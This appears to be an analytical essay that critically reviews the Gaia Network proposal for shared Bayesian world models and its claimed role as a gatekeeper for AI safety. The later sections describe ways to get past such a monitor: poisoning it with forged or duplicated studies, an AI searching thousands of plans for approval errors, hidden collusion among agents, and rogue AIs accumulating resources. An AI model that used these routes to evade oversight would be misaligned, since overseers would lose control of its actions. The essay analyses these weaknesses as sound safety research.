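Inverse-variance weighting relies on each study's stated uncertainty, so a careless or dishonest researcher could gain influence by understating it. Kaufmann and Leventov therefore let each node (a participating study or agent) choose its own weights using a metamodel, a model of how far to trust other models. A simple metamodel would rate a study by how useful other nodes have found it. A more careful one might look for networks of fraudulent contributors, or consider the publisher's credentials and any independent checks of the data.

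As a result, the pooled distribution depends on which node computes it. Suppose one node doubts the study that found 20 and treats its standard deviation as 10 instead of 5. It then gives both studies equal weight and gets a mean of 15 with a standard deviation of 7.1. The proposal allows such differences in the short term, but nodes are expected to converge on the same metamodels as evidence about quality accumulates.

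In the December post, they give an argument for convergence that they call heuristic. If most of what is in the network is roughly true, agents that start from it and add observations will correct its errors. Nobody can delete anything, so bad models add noise but can't erase good ones, and agents can always go back and lower the weight of a source that turns out to be unreliable. The network's proposers compare this to open-source software, where many contributors find and repair each other's mistakes. They were still looking for direct evidence when they wrote.

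The comparison is weaker where observations are scarce. A programmer can usually run a program and see whether it fails, but a node assessing a study of soil carbon may have no measurements of its own, so its metamodel has to rely on other nodes' assessments of the study. Metamodels are also models on the network and can share its mistakes. If nodes base their trust on one another's, they may converge on an error.

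The primer's fourth step also brings back the double counting that affected the agents who shared conclusions. The geneticist's posterior of 20 already includes the two earlier studies, because she used them as her prior. If another node pools all three published results, 20, 10 and her 20, as if they were independent, it gets 19.1 with a standard deviation of 3.0. The correct answer is her own result, 20 with a standard deviation of 4.1, so the second node's estimate is only slightly off but it is far too confident.

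As in the belief-sharing simulations, the solution is to share only the new evidence, here 30 with a standard deviation of 10. Any node could also recover this evidence by subtracting the geneticist's prior from her posterior, if it knew which prior she had used. The update chains might supply this information. But in the steps described to the geneticist, she publishes her posterior, and neither post gives a rule for removing the prior. The December post lists a related unresolved question, whether passing messages between agents is enough to assign credit properly and keep agents from getting stuck on their initial beliefs.

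### Free energy as a unit of account

The Gaia Network would use free energy to measure value. If new information lowered an agent's variational free energy, the size of the drop would be the information's value to that agent. A drop in expected free energy would likewise measure the value of a better plan. Both are measured in nats, so an agent could in principle compare the value of a new dataset, a better model and a better plan.

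The geneticist's case, again as an illustration, shows how the accounting might work. As in the hot room, her free energy after an exact update equals the surprise of her result. Without the network, she might start from a nearly flat prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 50, and her result of 30 would have a surprise of 5.02 nats. With the pooled prior, whose mean is 18, the surprise is 3.91 nats, so the two earlier studies together were worth a reduction of 1.11 nats to her.

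How much of that does each study deserve? Taking them in one at a time gives a different answer for each order:

| Order in which she takes them in | Credit to the study that found 20 | Credit to the study that found 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The study that found 20, then the other | 1.29 | −0.18 |
| The study that found 10, then the other | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.97 | 0.14 |

If the study that found 10 arrives second, it earns a negative credit, because it moves her prior further from what her harvests happened to show. The average in the bottom row is its Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint gain fairly among contributors. Kaufmann and his team suggested using Shapley values for their contribution scores, although calculating them over all possible orders takes a lot of computation when there are many contributors.

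A study can receive negative credit and still be right. Her harvests were noisy, and the true improvement could well be nearer 10 than 30. Credit therefore depends on the receiver and what they have seen so far, and in the short run it favours studies that agree with the receiver's data. Later evidence could correct this, and the permanent record lets a node reconsider, but a researcher whose unpopular result takes ten years to prove right would wait ten years for the credit.

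Funders were meant to be among the main users of these accounts. In the primer's example, a charitable foundation that wants to reward the most useful research asks the network how much each study reduced uncertainty elsewhere, instead of counting citations. Other models would predict which studies were likely to reduce uncertainty most in future, so that funders could pay in advance. Kaufmann and Leventov add that modelling habits differ between fields, so a nat in agronomy may not be worth the same as a nat in medicine. They suggest a conversion constant for each field but do not explain how to choose it.

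Most of the economic system had not yet been worked out. An agent's free energy reduction depends on its own model, but buyers and sellers need a common price. Kaufmann and Leventov wrote that getting from accounts to automatic pricing and trading required more work, including on whether one agent's nats could be exchanged for another's. They deferred the fuller treatment to a longer paper, along with the reasons for expecting the accounting system to have attractive properties. The primer also left the market for knowledge, and how agents would hire one another, to future papers.

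A comment under the December post gives an example of what the market was supposed to do. A startup with a meal-planning app might want to sell its users' anonymised data to hedge funds that trade shares in food companies. Now it would have to negotiate with each fund and guess at a fair price. On the Gaia Network, it would publish a description of the data, and the network would find the buyers and set the price. The authors had not yet designed this matching and pricing step.

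### Decision engines

Most of the demand for the network's models would come from decision engines, programs that simulate the results of possible plans. In the primer's example, the manager of a 30,000-hectare farm faces worn-out soil, herbicide-resistant weeds and increasingly erratic weather. Her farm software queries the network and builds a digital copy of the farm, informed by experiments and other farms. She can then try combinations of seeds and farming methods on the copy to see the likely yield and risk of crop failure next season, and the effects on the soil over many years.

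The weights that a node chose earlier can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose the new maize pays for itself only if it raises yields by at least 10 per cent. An engine that uses the pooled estimate of 18, with a standard deviation of 4.5, puts the chance of a loss at about 4 per cent. An engine that gives the first study less weight, and uses 15 with a standard deviation of 7.1, puts it at about 24 per cent. Both engines followed the protocol, but a cautious farmer might buy the seed based on the first estimate and refuse it based on the second.

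The same kind of program could work at a larger scale. If a food company's suppliers all gave its head limited access to their models, she could simulate different investments across the supply chain under several climate scenarios. An engine might also design contracts that make cooperation worthwhile for every supplier, and the engine could then join the network as a model itself.

The December post gives some decision engines considerably more authority, comparing them to regulators, which can order banks to change how they model risk or break a large company into smaller ones. An engine in this role would decide which agents existed and how they modelled the world. In replies to readers, the authors accepted that the network would need conventional governance for a very long time, perhaps for ever, and that its relation to existing law was still largely unsettled.

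### The Fangorn prototype

Besides the design, the Gaia Network's proponents could point to Digital Gaia, Kaufmann's company, which started in 2022 with an environmental purpose. In its first white paper, Kaufmann and his team argued that no institution can credibly make decisions on nature's behalf. They reasoned that people have more power and better information than the ecosystems they use, and that the damage comes back to people too slowly to hold them to account. They proposed software agents tied to particular places that would give an ecosystem a voice in the economy.

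Digital Gaia's *A Web3 native AI brain for the regenerative economy* also made a business case. It argued that small conservation projects could not afford the firms that certify carbon credits, and so could not sell credits to the investors who wanted them. The company planned to assess each project with its models and issue "proof of impact" credits.

Fangorn was the prototype that Digital Gaia built for this purpose, and the company demonstrated it in the first half of 2023. Its main partner was Savimbo, an organisation that manages several community-led projects in Colombia in agroecology, which is farming that works with the local ecosystem. Each Fangorn node was a Gaia agent for one plot of land, and its goal was for the plot to become a healthy ecosystem. As Kaufmann and Leventov describe it, a node:

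- chose a model and data sources suited to the plot;
- estimated the model's parameters from the project's own reports and public satellite data;
- predicted the future state of the land and, where the model allowed, recommended actions to improve it;
- shared its estimates with other nodes, in an arrangement that followed the hierarchy of the model.

The result was an assessment of the project's past and likely future performance, which investors and credit buyers could use and software could verify. Kaufmann and his team explain that the software would store each calculation in a permanent, cryptographically signed record so that others could reproduce it. Such a record can show that nobody altered the calculation, but not that the reports used in it were accurate.

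The team used GPT-4, then a new OpenAI language model, through ChatGPT to turn expert knowledge, published research and field reports into code for a hierarchical model. A separate engine, built on the probabilistic programming library NumPyro, then did the statistical calculations. This separation meant that an agronomist could, in principle, read the model and correct a mistaken assumption before anyone relied on it.

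Large parts of the Gaia Network were missing from Fangorn. Kaufmann wrote in a comment that the team had not fully implemented or validated the free energy economics or the trust models. He thought a small, controlled pilot could work without them, but a large open network could not. Replying to a reader of the primer, its authors said they had not yet developed any way to detect collusion between agents. The company had lacked the money to turn Fangorn into a finished product, and in January 2024 the primer still listed it as "coming soon".

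| Part of the design | State by January 2024 |
|---|---|
| Estimates and predictions for one plot | In the prototype |
| Sharing of estimates between plots | In the prototype |
| Recommended actions | In the prototype, for some models |
| Free energy economics | Not fully implemented or validated |
| Trust models | Not fully implemented or validated |
| Detection of collusion | No mechanism developed |
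| Platform ready for general use | Not built |

The network's proponents nonetheless wrote that they knew the design worked because they had built a prototype. They said it showed that connecting real decisions to a shared model was possible, valuable and "not that difficult". Kaufmann expected the network to grow in four steps. First, farmers would benefit at once from models based on published research. Second, their results would make everyone's estimates more accurate and easier to check. Third, the remaining uncertainty would attract scientists. Fourth, the network would spread to other fields, such as greenhouses and their energy use. He said the pilot had validated the first two steps and that its users kept calling to ask for a finished version.

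The posts establish only that the team built working software, connected it to real projects and produced assessments with it. If users did keep calling, some of them found the assessments useful or hoped they would help to sell credits. Neither post reports how many plots were involved, how accurate the predictions were, or how the assessments compared with those of an ordinary certifier.

In the second step, Kaufmann expected estimates from different sources to agree and their margins of error to shrink as more farmers joined. In the simple pooling above, though, the margin shrinks whether or not the sources agree. If the second maize study had found 100 instead of 10, the pooled estimate would have jumped to 36, and its standard deviation would still have been 4.5. Models that allow for differences between sites handle this better, but even they can give a narrow margin around a wrong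 estimate if every site reports with the same bias. In a system that awards credits, every project has a reason to report that its land is doing well. Digital Gaia could have tested for this by comparing the models' predictions with soil samples that were not used to build them, but the posts mention no such test.

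## Would the Gaia Network have made advanced AI safer, and what did readers say?

The prototype, Fangorn, assessed farmland, so it provides no evidence about AI, and the safety argument depends on the full design. Kaufmann and Leventov reason that if a farmer can use a network of models to predict the likely effects of a new seed, a regulator can also use it to predict the likely effects of an AI's plan. Somebody could then block the dangerous plans.

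*Gaia Network* has a narrower aim than giving AI good values. It takes up Dalrymple's question of how to build an AI system that helps to end the "acute risk period" without creating worse risks of its own. During that period, some developer could release a catastrophically dangerous AI and nobody could stop it. An AI that got past the network's checks might still have goals its makers didn't intend, but the hope is that it couldn't act on them where the result would be a disaster.

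### Three plans for a gatekeeper

A gatekeeper is a system that estimates the risk of another AI's proposed action and can block it. The Gaia Network shares this idea with the Open Agency Architecture and a plan by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

In the Open Agency Architecture, AI systems close to human-level generality would build a detailed simulation of the world. People would state rough preferences about what happens in it and rule out catastrophes. Developers would then train an AI inside the simulation and prove mathematically that it respects those limits before letting it act in the real world. Dalrymple wants the simulation to use infra-Bayesian models, which contain a set of probability distributions instead of one and score a plan by how it does under the least favorable one. This suits questions where nobody knows the right probabilities.

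Bengio proposes an "AI scientist", a comprehensive probabilistic model of the world that would assess every high-stakes action proposed by any AI agent. As the *Gaia Network* primer describes it, the plan doesn't try to make each agent safe. But the AI scientist needs "epistemic humility", meaning it must treat its own ignorance as a reason for caution. Otherwise it would confidently approve actions that look safe only because its model is incomplete.

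Kaufmann and Leventov claim that their network could do the AI scientist's job in a distributed form.

| | Open Agency Architecture | Bengio's AI scientist | Gaia Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the world model | AI services, drawing on human ideas | One central project | Scientists, companies and AI systems, each covering what they know |
| How formal it is | Formal enough for mathematical proof | Probabilities that include the model's own uncertainty | Approximate Bayesian models, perhaps looser ones later |
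| What clears an action | A proof that the AI keeps within limits | A low enough estimate of risk | A low enough estimate of risk from a decision engine |
| Who acts | AI policies trained for limited tasks | Other AI agents | Gaia agents, and the people and organisations they advise |

Many of the objections that the Gaia Network's proponents raise to the Open Agency Architecture are political. They find it unclear who would train and deploy the AI policies, what legal status these would have, and whether private companies would still make decisions or the plan implies a planned economy. They also say it would need new institutions to get scientists to contribute, and they doubt that the model of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, could grow a thousandfold. The Gaia Network, they argue, could start within today's regulated capitalism, and people would contribute because it paid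 them to. This is a reasonable argument about how to begin.

The Gaia Network gives up some of the formality of Dalrymple's plan. Kaufmann and Leventov place it between that plan and the real economy, which nobody has formalised. They argue that formal guarantees based on an oversimplified model lead to false certainty. They are right, since a proof about a simulation covers nothing that the simulation leaves out. But a risk estimate from an oversimplified model has the same defect, so the argument favours their network only if its models turn out to be better.

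Both rival plans have since gained organisations to develop them, though they are still a long way from a model of the whole world that a gatekeeper could rely on. *Open Agency Architecture*, the forums' reference page on Dalrymple's plan, by Chipmonk, Leventov and niplav, directs readers to the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research. It names Atlas Computing as the organisation meant to house the work, and lists the Gaia Network as a variant that does not descend directly from Dalrymple's plan. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop his plan.

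### Would the network converge on the truth?

Kaufmann and Leventov argue that new observations would gradually correct the network's errors, but this depends on nodes being able to filter out bad contributions. They add that filtering takes little effort once the network's knowledge is accurate, because nodes can compare new claims with what they already know. They describe error correction and filtering as reinforcing each other, and expect accuracy to attract users, who then improve it further.

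The loop can also work against the network. If its models start out poor, it has little to compare new claims with, so it filters them badly and the models stay poor. The argument shows that a good network would tend to remain good, but not how a new one, with few contributors and no record of who is reliable, would become good.

Kaufmann and Leventov identify another weakness in a footnote. Bayesian updating can correct almost any mistaken belief, but not a probability of exactly zero. A node that gives some danger a probability of one in a million reaches about even odds after ten observations, each four times as likely if the danger is real, while a node that starts at zero will still be at zero after ten thousand. Modellers rarely assign a zero on purpose, but they do it without noticing when they choose too simple a structure, such as a crop model with no variable for a fungus that hasn't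 yet appeared. Kaufmann and Leventov write that this happens routinely and is a major reason the design relies so heavily on metamodels.

If a model of farm yields leaves out a fungus, somebody will notice and add it. AI safety is harder because the most important dangers may be ones that no contributor has thought of, and pooling a thousand models that all lack the same variable doesn't supply it. Kaufmann and Leventov limit their claim to "materially relevant" errors, which they expect further observations, experiments and actions to correct. A mistaken belief about how an AI could cause a catastrophe is relevant, but it might not be corrected until the catastrophe happens.

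### One false study

Kaufmann and Leventov also rely on the permanent record to protect the network against deliberate attack. But other studies draw their priors from the pooled distribution, which a false study can shift a long way.

In the maize example, two published studies gave a pooled improvement of 18 per cent with a standard deviation of 4.5. If somebody then publishes a false study reporting an improvement of 60 per cent with a standard deviation of 2, inverse-variance weighting gives it a weight of 1/4 = 0.25, against 0.05 for the two genuine studies together. The pooled estimate rises to (0.05 × 18 + 0.25 × 60) / 0.30 = 53 per cent, and its standard deviation falls to 1.8. The genuine studies are still in the record, but everyone who draws a prior now gets an estimate nearly three times as high as theirs, stated with more confidence.

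If a node's trust model instead gives the false study one hundredth of its weight, or 0.0025, the pooled estimate is 20, with a standard deviation of 4.4, and the attack does little harm. The whole difference between 53 and 20 comes from the trust weight, which neither the permanent record nor Bayes' rule provides. So the claim that the network resists bad data depends on the trust models, which the team had not finished.

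The trust models may be hard to build. A node could catch this particular forgery from the numbers alone, since 60 is more than eight standard deviations from the honest pool even after allowing for both margins of error. A more careful forger would report 25, which is about 1.4 standard deviations away and well within the range of honest disagreement. At full weight, that report would still move the pool to 24. A rule that discounts outliers would also discount real discoveries, such as the first honest study to find that a new technique raises yields by 60 per cent.

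A forger could also get around the discounting by publishing the false study a hundred times under different names. Even if each copy gets one hundredth of the original weight, their total weight is again 0.25, and the pooled estimate returns to 53. Nodes therefore have to judge whether their sources are independent as well as honest. A metamodel that relies on other nodes' ratings wouldn't help, since a hundred invented contributors could rate one another highly.

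Kaufmann and Leventov compare the network to an immune system, which gets better at recognising threats as it meets more of them. The comparison assumes that nodes eventually find out which studies were false, because nodes that never find out learn to trust the forger.

### Judging an AI's plan

When an AI proposes an action, a decision engine would simulate it under several models and average the results, weighting each model by its probability, which statisticians call marginalisation. The *Gaia Network* primer claims that the engines could use this method to fill in every term of a risk formula that Bengio sketched.

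Suppose an AI asks to replace the control software of a power grid, and the gatekeeper blocks anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of serious harm. The engine gives one model a 95 per cent chance of being right, and under that model the chance of a long blackout is 0.1 per cent. Under a rival model, which has the other 5 per cent, the chance is 20 per cent. The weighted average is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.1 per cent, so the gatekeeper blocks the change, even though it would have passed under the more probable model alone. Epistemic humility is supposed to work this way. But if somebody publishes false evidence that cuts the rival model's share from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the average falls to 0.3 per cent and the gatekeeper approves the change.

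Even with honest data, the AI can search for the gatekeeper's mistakes. Suppose the gatekeeper wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 10,000. An AI that submits a single dangerous plan will almost certainly fail, but one that can try 10,000 different plans has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through, if the errors are independent. An error rate that is fine for farmers may therefore be useless against an adversary. Dalrymple's insistence on proof makes more sense against such an opponent, because a proof covers every behaviour the model can represent, including those the AI would have found by searching.

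The network's usefulness for safety would also depend on what it models well. Kaufmann and Leventov count it as a strength that no part of the network is specific to AI safety, which would be a "fringe benefit". If so, the models will be best where people trade and measure the most, whereas a dangerous plan might involve a pathogen or an attack on computer systems. Some organisations have reasons to model such things, but they also have strong reasons not to share the models.

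The primer covers only models whose parameters have human-readable names and meanings, and leaves neural networks to a future article. The AI that submits the plan would most likely be a neural network. An engine could then estimate the consequences of the submitted plan, but it would have no model of whether the AI meant to carry it out.

Finally, the engine needs a definition of which outcomes count as harm, and to whom. In a comment under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the *Gaia Network* primer, Leventov conceded that "there is a lot to be done there". He and Kaufmann hadn't settled how to combine people's preferences or who could claim a say over a given system. Their diagram has a small arrow from people to the decision engines, labelled "Review and oversight", and he acknowledged that a great deal would have to happen at that step.

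### A transparent economy with less room for rogue AI

Kaufmann and Leventov propose a fallback, which they call a civilisational safety net, in case nobody finishes a gatekeeper before rogue AIs become dangerous. They argue that if a significant part of the economy already ran through the Gaia Network, a rogue AI would find it harder to gather resources in secret, because activity on the network is transparent, its models are hard to fool, and it has "built-in anti-collusion mechanisms".

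The mechanisms against collusion did not exist. An appendix to *Gaia Network* lists developing concrete ones as an open research task. Whether the models are hard to fool again depends on the trust weights.

Transparency conflicts with another of the network's selling points, privacy. The geneticist publishes her estimates but keeps her harvest data private. Businesses would want at least as much protection, and Kaufmann and Leventov promised to explain how the network could keep their information private, since many wouldn't join otherwise. The more data participants keep private, the less a regulator can see. For this kind of problem, Leventov proposes zero-knowledge computation, which lets someone prove a claim about their data without revealing the data. A company could prove that it had followed a particular rule, for instance. But this only helps with claims that somebody thought to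 ask about, and it can't show that the underlying data were true.

Partial coverage would have some value, much as requiring banks to report suspicious payments makes money laundering harder without ending it. But a rogue AI could still operate in the rest of the economy, so the fallback needs very wide adoption. Leventov accepted that bringing as much economic activity as possible onto the network would be politically hard, but he thought it would be easier than replacing much of the current economic system, which he took Dalrymple's plan to require.

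### Collusion, and whether general AI may join

Kaufmann and Leventov acknowledge that, under their design, artificial agents could still collude against humanity and the rest of the living world. They believe that mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested participants to a wanted result, could rule this out with very high certainty. Their belief rests on six general principles for preventing collusion, proposed by Eric Drexler, an engineer whose work also helped shape the Open Agency Architecture. They say the Gaia Network follows all six or could be made to, but somebody still has to formalise the principles and prove that they work. Leventov later called this "a research bet".

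The Gaia Network couldn't use the obvious safeguard against collusion, keeping agents from communicating, because its agents are supposed to exchange beliefs constantly. A monitor couldn't treat a message between agents as a warning sign, so it would have to work out which of millions of legitimate-looking estimates were part of a scheme.

Kaufmann and Leventov also leave open whether to let artificial general intelligence (AGI) into the network. An AGI that joined as a Gaia agent might subvert any protections the network had against collusion. They write that nobody has to settle this to build a first version, because the wider plan assumes that governments will limit the spread of AGI by monitoring computing hardware. But they note that the network would pay people to build better agents, which would create pressure to upgrade those agents into AGIs. They grant that this could be an extra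 risk of their design compared with Dalrymple's.

A week after the first post, Leventov wrote that the design's decision engines would need AGI and that Gaia agents would supply them with models and data. He wanted to govern the engines by controlling what they could learn from the network, but said he and Kaufmann had no concrete mechanism for doing so yet. On this account, the AGI would be the gatekeeper, so the network's safety would depend on the AGI judging risks honestly. That is much of what the gatekeeper was supposed to make unnecessary.

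### What would it save anyone?

The discussion under the December post did not reach any of these problems. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who also writes about neuroscience, found the whole post very confusing and asked for many more concrete examples, such as five made-up Gaia agents with an explanation of what each would do for the person or institution using it.

Leventov pointed to the farmland agent in the appendix and listed others, including one that recommends news and papers and one that suggests learning materials based on what a student has already covered. Byrnes replied that anyone could already build all of those, and asked what would be different if they belonged to the Gaia Network.

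Leventov admitted that the Gaia Network would do little at first, when it had few models and offered little or no advantage to those who joined. He thought it more promising for startups to build such tools separately and adopt a common protocol only once they had grown enough to gain from exchanging information. The protocol would then save them the time and money of negotiating each exchange separately. The safety benefit would come from having most of the economy in one transparent system.

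This is hard to reconcile with the case for the Gaia Network as a project. If independent startups come first and the protocol comes when they want it, there is little for anyone to build now. Leventov worked on it anyway because AGI might arrive soon, so he wanted work on the protocol to meet the startups "somewhere in the middle".

Byrnes then asked for a story, invented if necessary, about one person building one AI tool who runs into a particular cost, and for an explanation of how the Gaia Network would remove it. He said a real developer who saw that cost as a central problem would be even better. He had tried to read everything Leventov linked to and couldn't come up with such a story himself. He described his request as friendly advice for future pitches and said he wasn't the target audience.

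Kaufmann replied that he had one, his own company. Digital Gaia had talked to people in farming, climate and conservation and concluded that these fields lacked a way of measuring environmental impact that buyers could trust. With existing products, a farmer couldn't find out why the software assumed that a hectare had stored a certain amount of carbon that year, or why it recommended rotating soybeans with alfalfa over growing only maize. Kaufmann wrote that Digital Gaia had designed connected local models to solve this problem, and that the pilot users wanted more.

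This is a substantive answer, and the cost is plausible. But much of the benefit he described comes from open models that people can inspect, which a single company could offer without a network. The network adds better starting estimates from other farms, but that gain is smaller and harder to demonstrate. A farmer's trust in a carbon figure also has little to do with AI risk, which was the subject of the post.

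Leventov's example was the meal-planning startup with data to sell to hedge funds. It fits Byrnes's request well because it has an identifiable company and a cost that company would recognise. Leventov then said it sounded just like Numerai Signals, an existing service where people supply stock-market predictions to a hedge fund. He argued that the Gaia Network would be more general, since food companies, logistics firms and public health agencies might buy the same data. That may be so, but the closest example anyone found already had a working solution in the most profitable part of the market. Kaufmann had asked Byrnes whether his answer helped, but the thread ends without a reply.

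### Bad actors and a sceptic

Kaufmann and Leventov wrote the primer partly in response to this thread, and its maize study and farm manager are the kind of story Byrnes wanted. On LessWrong, a reader thought the primer described a powerful tool and asked how Kaufmann and Leventov would keep bad actors from using it to get dual-use information, which can be used for harm as well as good.

The reader had asked about a bad actor who might contribute nothing false and simply ask questions, but Leventov answered mostly about collusion, trust models and ordinary governance. An engine that can estimate how much harm a plan would cause can also rank plans by harm, so anyone who can query it freely could use it to find the worst one. The same is true of Bengio's AI scientist, so a gatekeeper needs strict control over who may use it. That control is easier in one guarded institution than on an open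 network where everyone is encouraged to ask questions.

The most thorough criticism came from Agustín Covarrubias, who commented on the copy of the primer posted to the Effective Altruism Forum on 26 January 2024. He had spent about two hours on both posts and was "deeply skeptical". He wrote that scientists would have to change how they plan, fund, do and publish research, and that businesses and individuals would then have to make their decisions with a complicated new system, all before advanced AI arrived. He added that most scientists barely knew Bayesian methods and even fewer wanted to use them. The plan reminded him of cryptocurrency proposals, which he said tend to combine a grand technical design with no practical plan for achieving it. He also asked why companies building AGI would agree to use the system even if it worked.

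Leventov agreed completely that the Gaia Network plan was very ambitious, unlikely to succeed overall and unlikely to win over many human users. But he argued that Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture was even more ambitious, because it needs AI to automate at least 99 per cent of the work of translating science into infra-Bayesian form, and far fewer scientists have heard of infra-Bayesianism than of Bayesian methods. The Gaia Network also needs a great deal of help from AI, he said, but less. He asked whether Covarrubias should therefore be even more sceptical of Dalrymple's plan.

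Covarrubias said that he was. He added that Dalrymple's plan was less specific and therefore harder to evaluate. Being less far-fetched than another plan is a weak recommendation. Leventov's reply also shows that both plans, awkwardly, need very capable AI to build the safeguard against very capable AI.

Leventov argued that the first users would be by far the hardest to convince, but that once enough AI systems planned with explicit models of the world, combining those models would be so beneficial that something like the Gaia Network would appear "pretty much by default". Covarrubias thought this sounded good but relied on many hidden premises, and that a convincing early product would settle the matter better than argument.

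Leventov didn't know what would lead AGI companies to adopt the approach. He suggested that they might become convinced it was safe, or that others might put economic pressure on them. He called this a collective action problem that any AI safety agenda would face. That is partly right, but some agendas require more of companies than others. Submitting every important action to an outside network requires more of a company than applying a method to its own model without changing its business.

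Covarrubias conceded that his comparison with cryptocurrency had been, at best, discrediting by association. He had also suspected that an older project was now being presented as AI safety. Leventov pointed out that the Collective Intelligence Project, a respected organisation, had also begun with governance before it turned to AI. Covarrubias found this "decently convincing", but he still didn't feel very good about the project's feasibility. The exchange ends with one of the network's proposers asking what an early product would have to show to change his mind.

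### After January 2024

Kaufmann and Leventov expected to soon publish their longer paper, which would cover the economics, add a second argument for convergence, and discuss the open problems more fully. They also promised engineering and research roadmaps. The case for safety in the two posts is therefore a sketch by their own description.

The *Gaia Network* primer announced two projects through SPAR, a programme that pairs students with mentors for AI safety research. One would work on the unsolved design, engineering and economic questions about using the network as a distributed AI scientist. The other would formalise the use of causal models based on free energy to measure AI safety, and test it on a computer. Both were sensible choices, since the safety case needed more of this kind of work.

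They also announced a Gaia Consortium of organisations and individuals. The primer lists some of the software its members were using or building: Ocean Protocol and DefraDB for managing data without a central owner, Sentient Hubs for making decisions based on several parties' models, and Fangorn, which was unfinished. The consortium's applications were for regional economies and sustainable supply chains, in line with the strategy of making the network useful first and a safeguard against AI second. In March 2026, Leventov still described himself on LessWrong as a founding member.

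Leventov's later writing kept the idea but made it less dependent on a single network. In *All of Roman Leventov's Comments + Replies*, he mentions a post of his that argues for what he calls differential knowledge interconnection. He thinks people should develop certain AI capabilities that he believes do more good than harm, including belief sharing between agents, learning from data that stay with their owners, and common formats for exchanging and checking claims. Most of these are parts of the Gaia Network, and companies could adopt any one of them without the others.

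## If people and AI share a model of the world, will their goals agree?

The Gaia Network would have given people and AI systems a shared set of models. In April 2023, eight months before he and Kaufmann announced the network, Leventov argued in *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile* that shared models matter more than shared goals. The piece began as a comment on a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that fits its makers' wishes during training but departs from them later.

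Leventov suspected that goals were the wrong thing to study. An active inference agent compares plans, each a sequence of predicted states and actions, takes the first step of the one that scores best, and then reconsiders. What an observer calls its goal is one of the predicted states along the way, and the agent may abandon it at the next step. He therefore wanted to align the generative model that produces the plans, and he divided that model, loosely, into three parts:

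- methods, meaning how the agent reasons, which covers epistemology (how anyone knows anything), rationality, logic and ethical deliberation;
- science, meaning the rules by which the world changes, from the laws of physics to rules of thumb about markets;
- facts, meaning the current state of the world, such as how much carbon dioxide is in the air.

Leventov thinks the order in which agents come to agree matters. Agents that reason alike can come to agree on science, and agents that share both their reasoning and their science can come to agree on facts. His 2023 slides keep this order and treat goals as a kind of fact. This is odd, because two people can want different things without either being wrong about anything, whereas if they disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong, and evidence may show which.

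### "Make people happy"

Leventov makes two claims, and the one in his title is easier to defend. Suppose somebody asks an AI to make people happy. The AI has to decide what happiness is, how to tell when people have become happy, whether the number of happy people matters, and whether harm to other living things in the process counts. It also has to decide whether it would be more ethical to end unhappiness by merging people with machines. An AI that answered these questions differently from the person who made the request could carry it out faithfully and still produce something horrible. Leventov rates the chance of success without prior agreement on such questions as "infinitesimal".

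A person and an AI need to share more background when the request is more open-ended and the AI is more powerful. A navigation program doesn't need to share a driver's ethics to find the quickest route, because the driver can see whether the route was quick and the program can do little besides find routes.

His other claim is that agreement on methods, science and facts is also enough, so that goal alignment "will take care of itself". Leventov doesn't set the argument out in steps, but it seems to run like this:

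1. An agent acts on whichever plan scores best.
2. The agent's generative model determines how each plan scores.
3. Two agents with the same generative model therefore score every plan alike and choose the same one.
4. A goal is only a predicted state within a plan.
5. So two agents with the same generative model have the same goals.

Step 2 relies on prior preferences, because a plan's risk depends on what the agent prefers, so beliefs alone can't produce a score. If "generative model" includes those preferences, the argument works, but it shows little more than that agents with the same beliefs and preferences will act the same way. If the term covers only methods, science and facts, step 2 is false.

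An active inference agent's preferences are formally part of its model, so it is easy to confuse sharing a model of the world with sharing preferences. The white paper by Friston and his co-authors has the same gap in its argument from shared models to shared goals.

### One cake, two agents

Two agents can share a model of the world and still have conflicting goals. In an invented example, agents A and B share every belief about a cake, including its weight, its taste, and what will happen if either of them reaches for it. Each agent's preferences, written as probabilities, are 0.90 for being the one holding the cake, 0.09 for the other agent holding it, and 0.01 for nobody holding it because it has ended up on the floor. A struggle would ruin the cake half the time and leave it with each agent a quarter of the time.

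Both can see who has the cake, so there is no ambiguity and a plan's expected free energy is just its risk. Lower is better:

| Plan | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the cake | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| B takes the cake | 2.41 | 0.11 |
| They toss a coin for it | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| They struggle over it | 1.89 | 1.89 |

Agents A and B agree about every number in this table. Each knows that the other's best plan is to take the cake. They still want different things, and more evidence about the cake wouldn't change that.

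Shared beliefs help here because both agents foresee that a struggle would be worse for each than a coin toss, so they have a reason to settle for the toss. But this works only if neither can simply take the cake. If A is much stronger, its best plan is the first row, and understanding B perfectly gives it no reason to hold back. In the ring simulation, too, understanding a partner better didn't lead to cooperation.

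Suppose instead that both agents want the hungrier one to have the cake, and both know that B is hungrier. They score every plan the same way, and A gives B the cake. If they disagreed about who was hungrier, they would conflict again. So Leventov is right that shared facts matter, but they produce a shared plan only because both agents already want the same thing.

A LessWrong commenter, winstonne, raised a sharper version of the problem under the post. If an agent were cloned and both copies were put in a place with only enough resources for one, they would have to compete. The copies have the same goals in a sense, winstonne wrote, but they aren't aligned even though they are identical.

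The clones are also a problem for step 3, even if the shared model includes preferences. Each prefers "I survive", but "I" refers to a different agent in each case. The meaning of a preference about oneself depends on who holds it, just as what each person in the dark room could reach depended on their position. Two agents can therefore hold identically worded preferences and have conflicting goals.

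Leventov replied that this was a valid caveat and that he should have given game theory more weight in the post. This is a bigger concession than it may seem, because competition for limited land, energy and computing hardware is one of the main things people fear from advanced AI.

He might have replied that agents who shared an ethics would not each want the cake for themselves, since his list of methods includes ethical deliberation. But then their goals would agree because of the shared ethics alone, whereas he credits the whole shared model. The ethics would also have to motivate the agents as well as give them the same beliefs. A could accept that B deserves the cake and take it anyway, as people often do, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone can sincerely judge an act right without being at all moved to do it. Many alignment researchers accept the orthogonality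 thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Leventov would need an argument against this thesis, which the post doesn't give.

He says that before anyone could align an AI's methods with ours, we would need a robust theory of intelligent agents in which epistemology, rationality, logic and ethics fit together. He compares this to the early, very ambitious research agenda of Soares's institute.

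### From critics to textbooks

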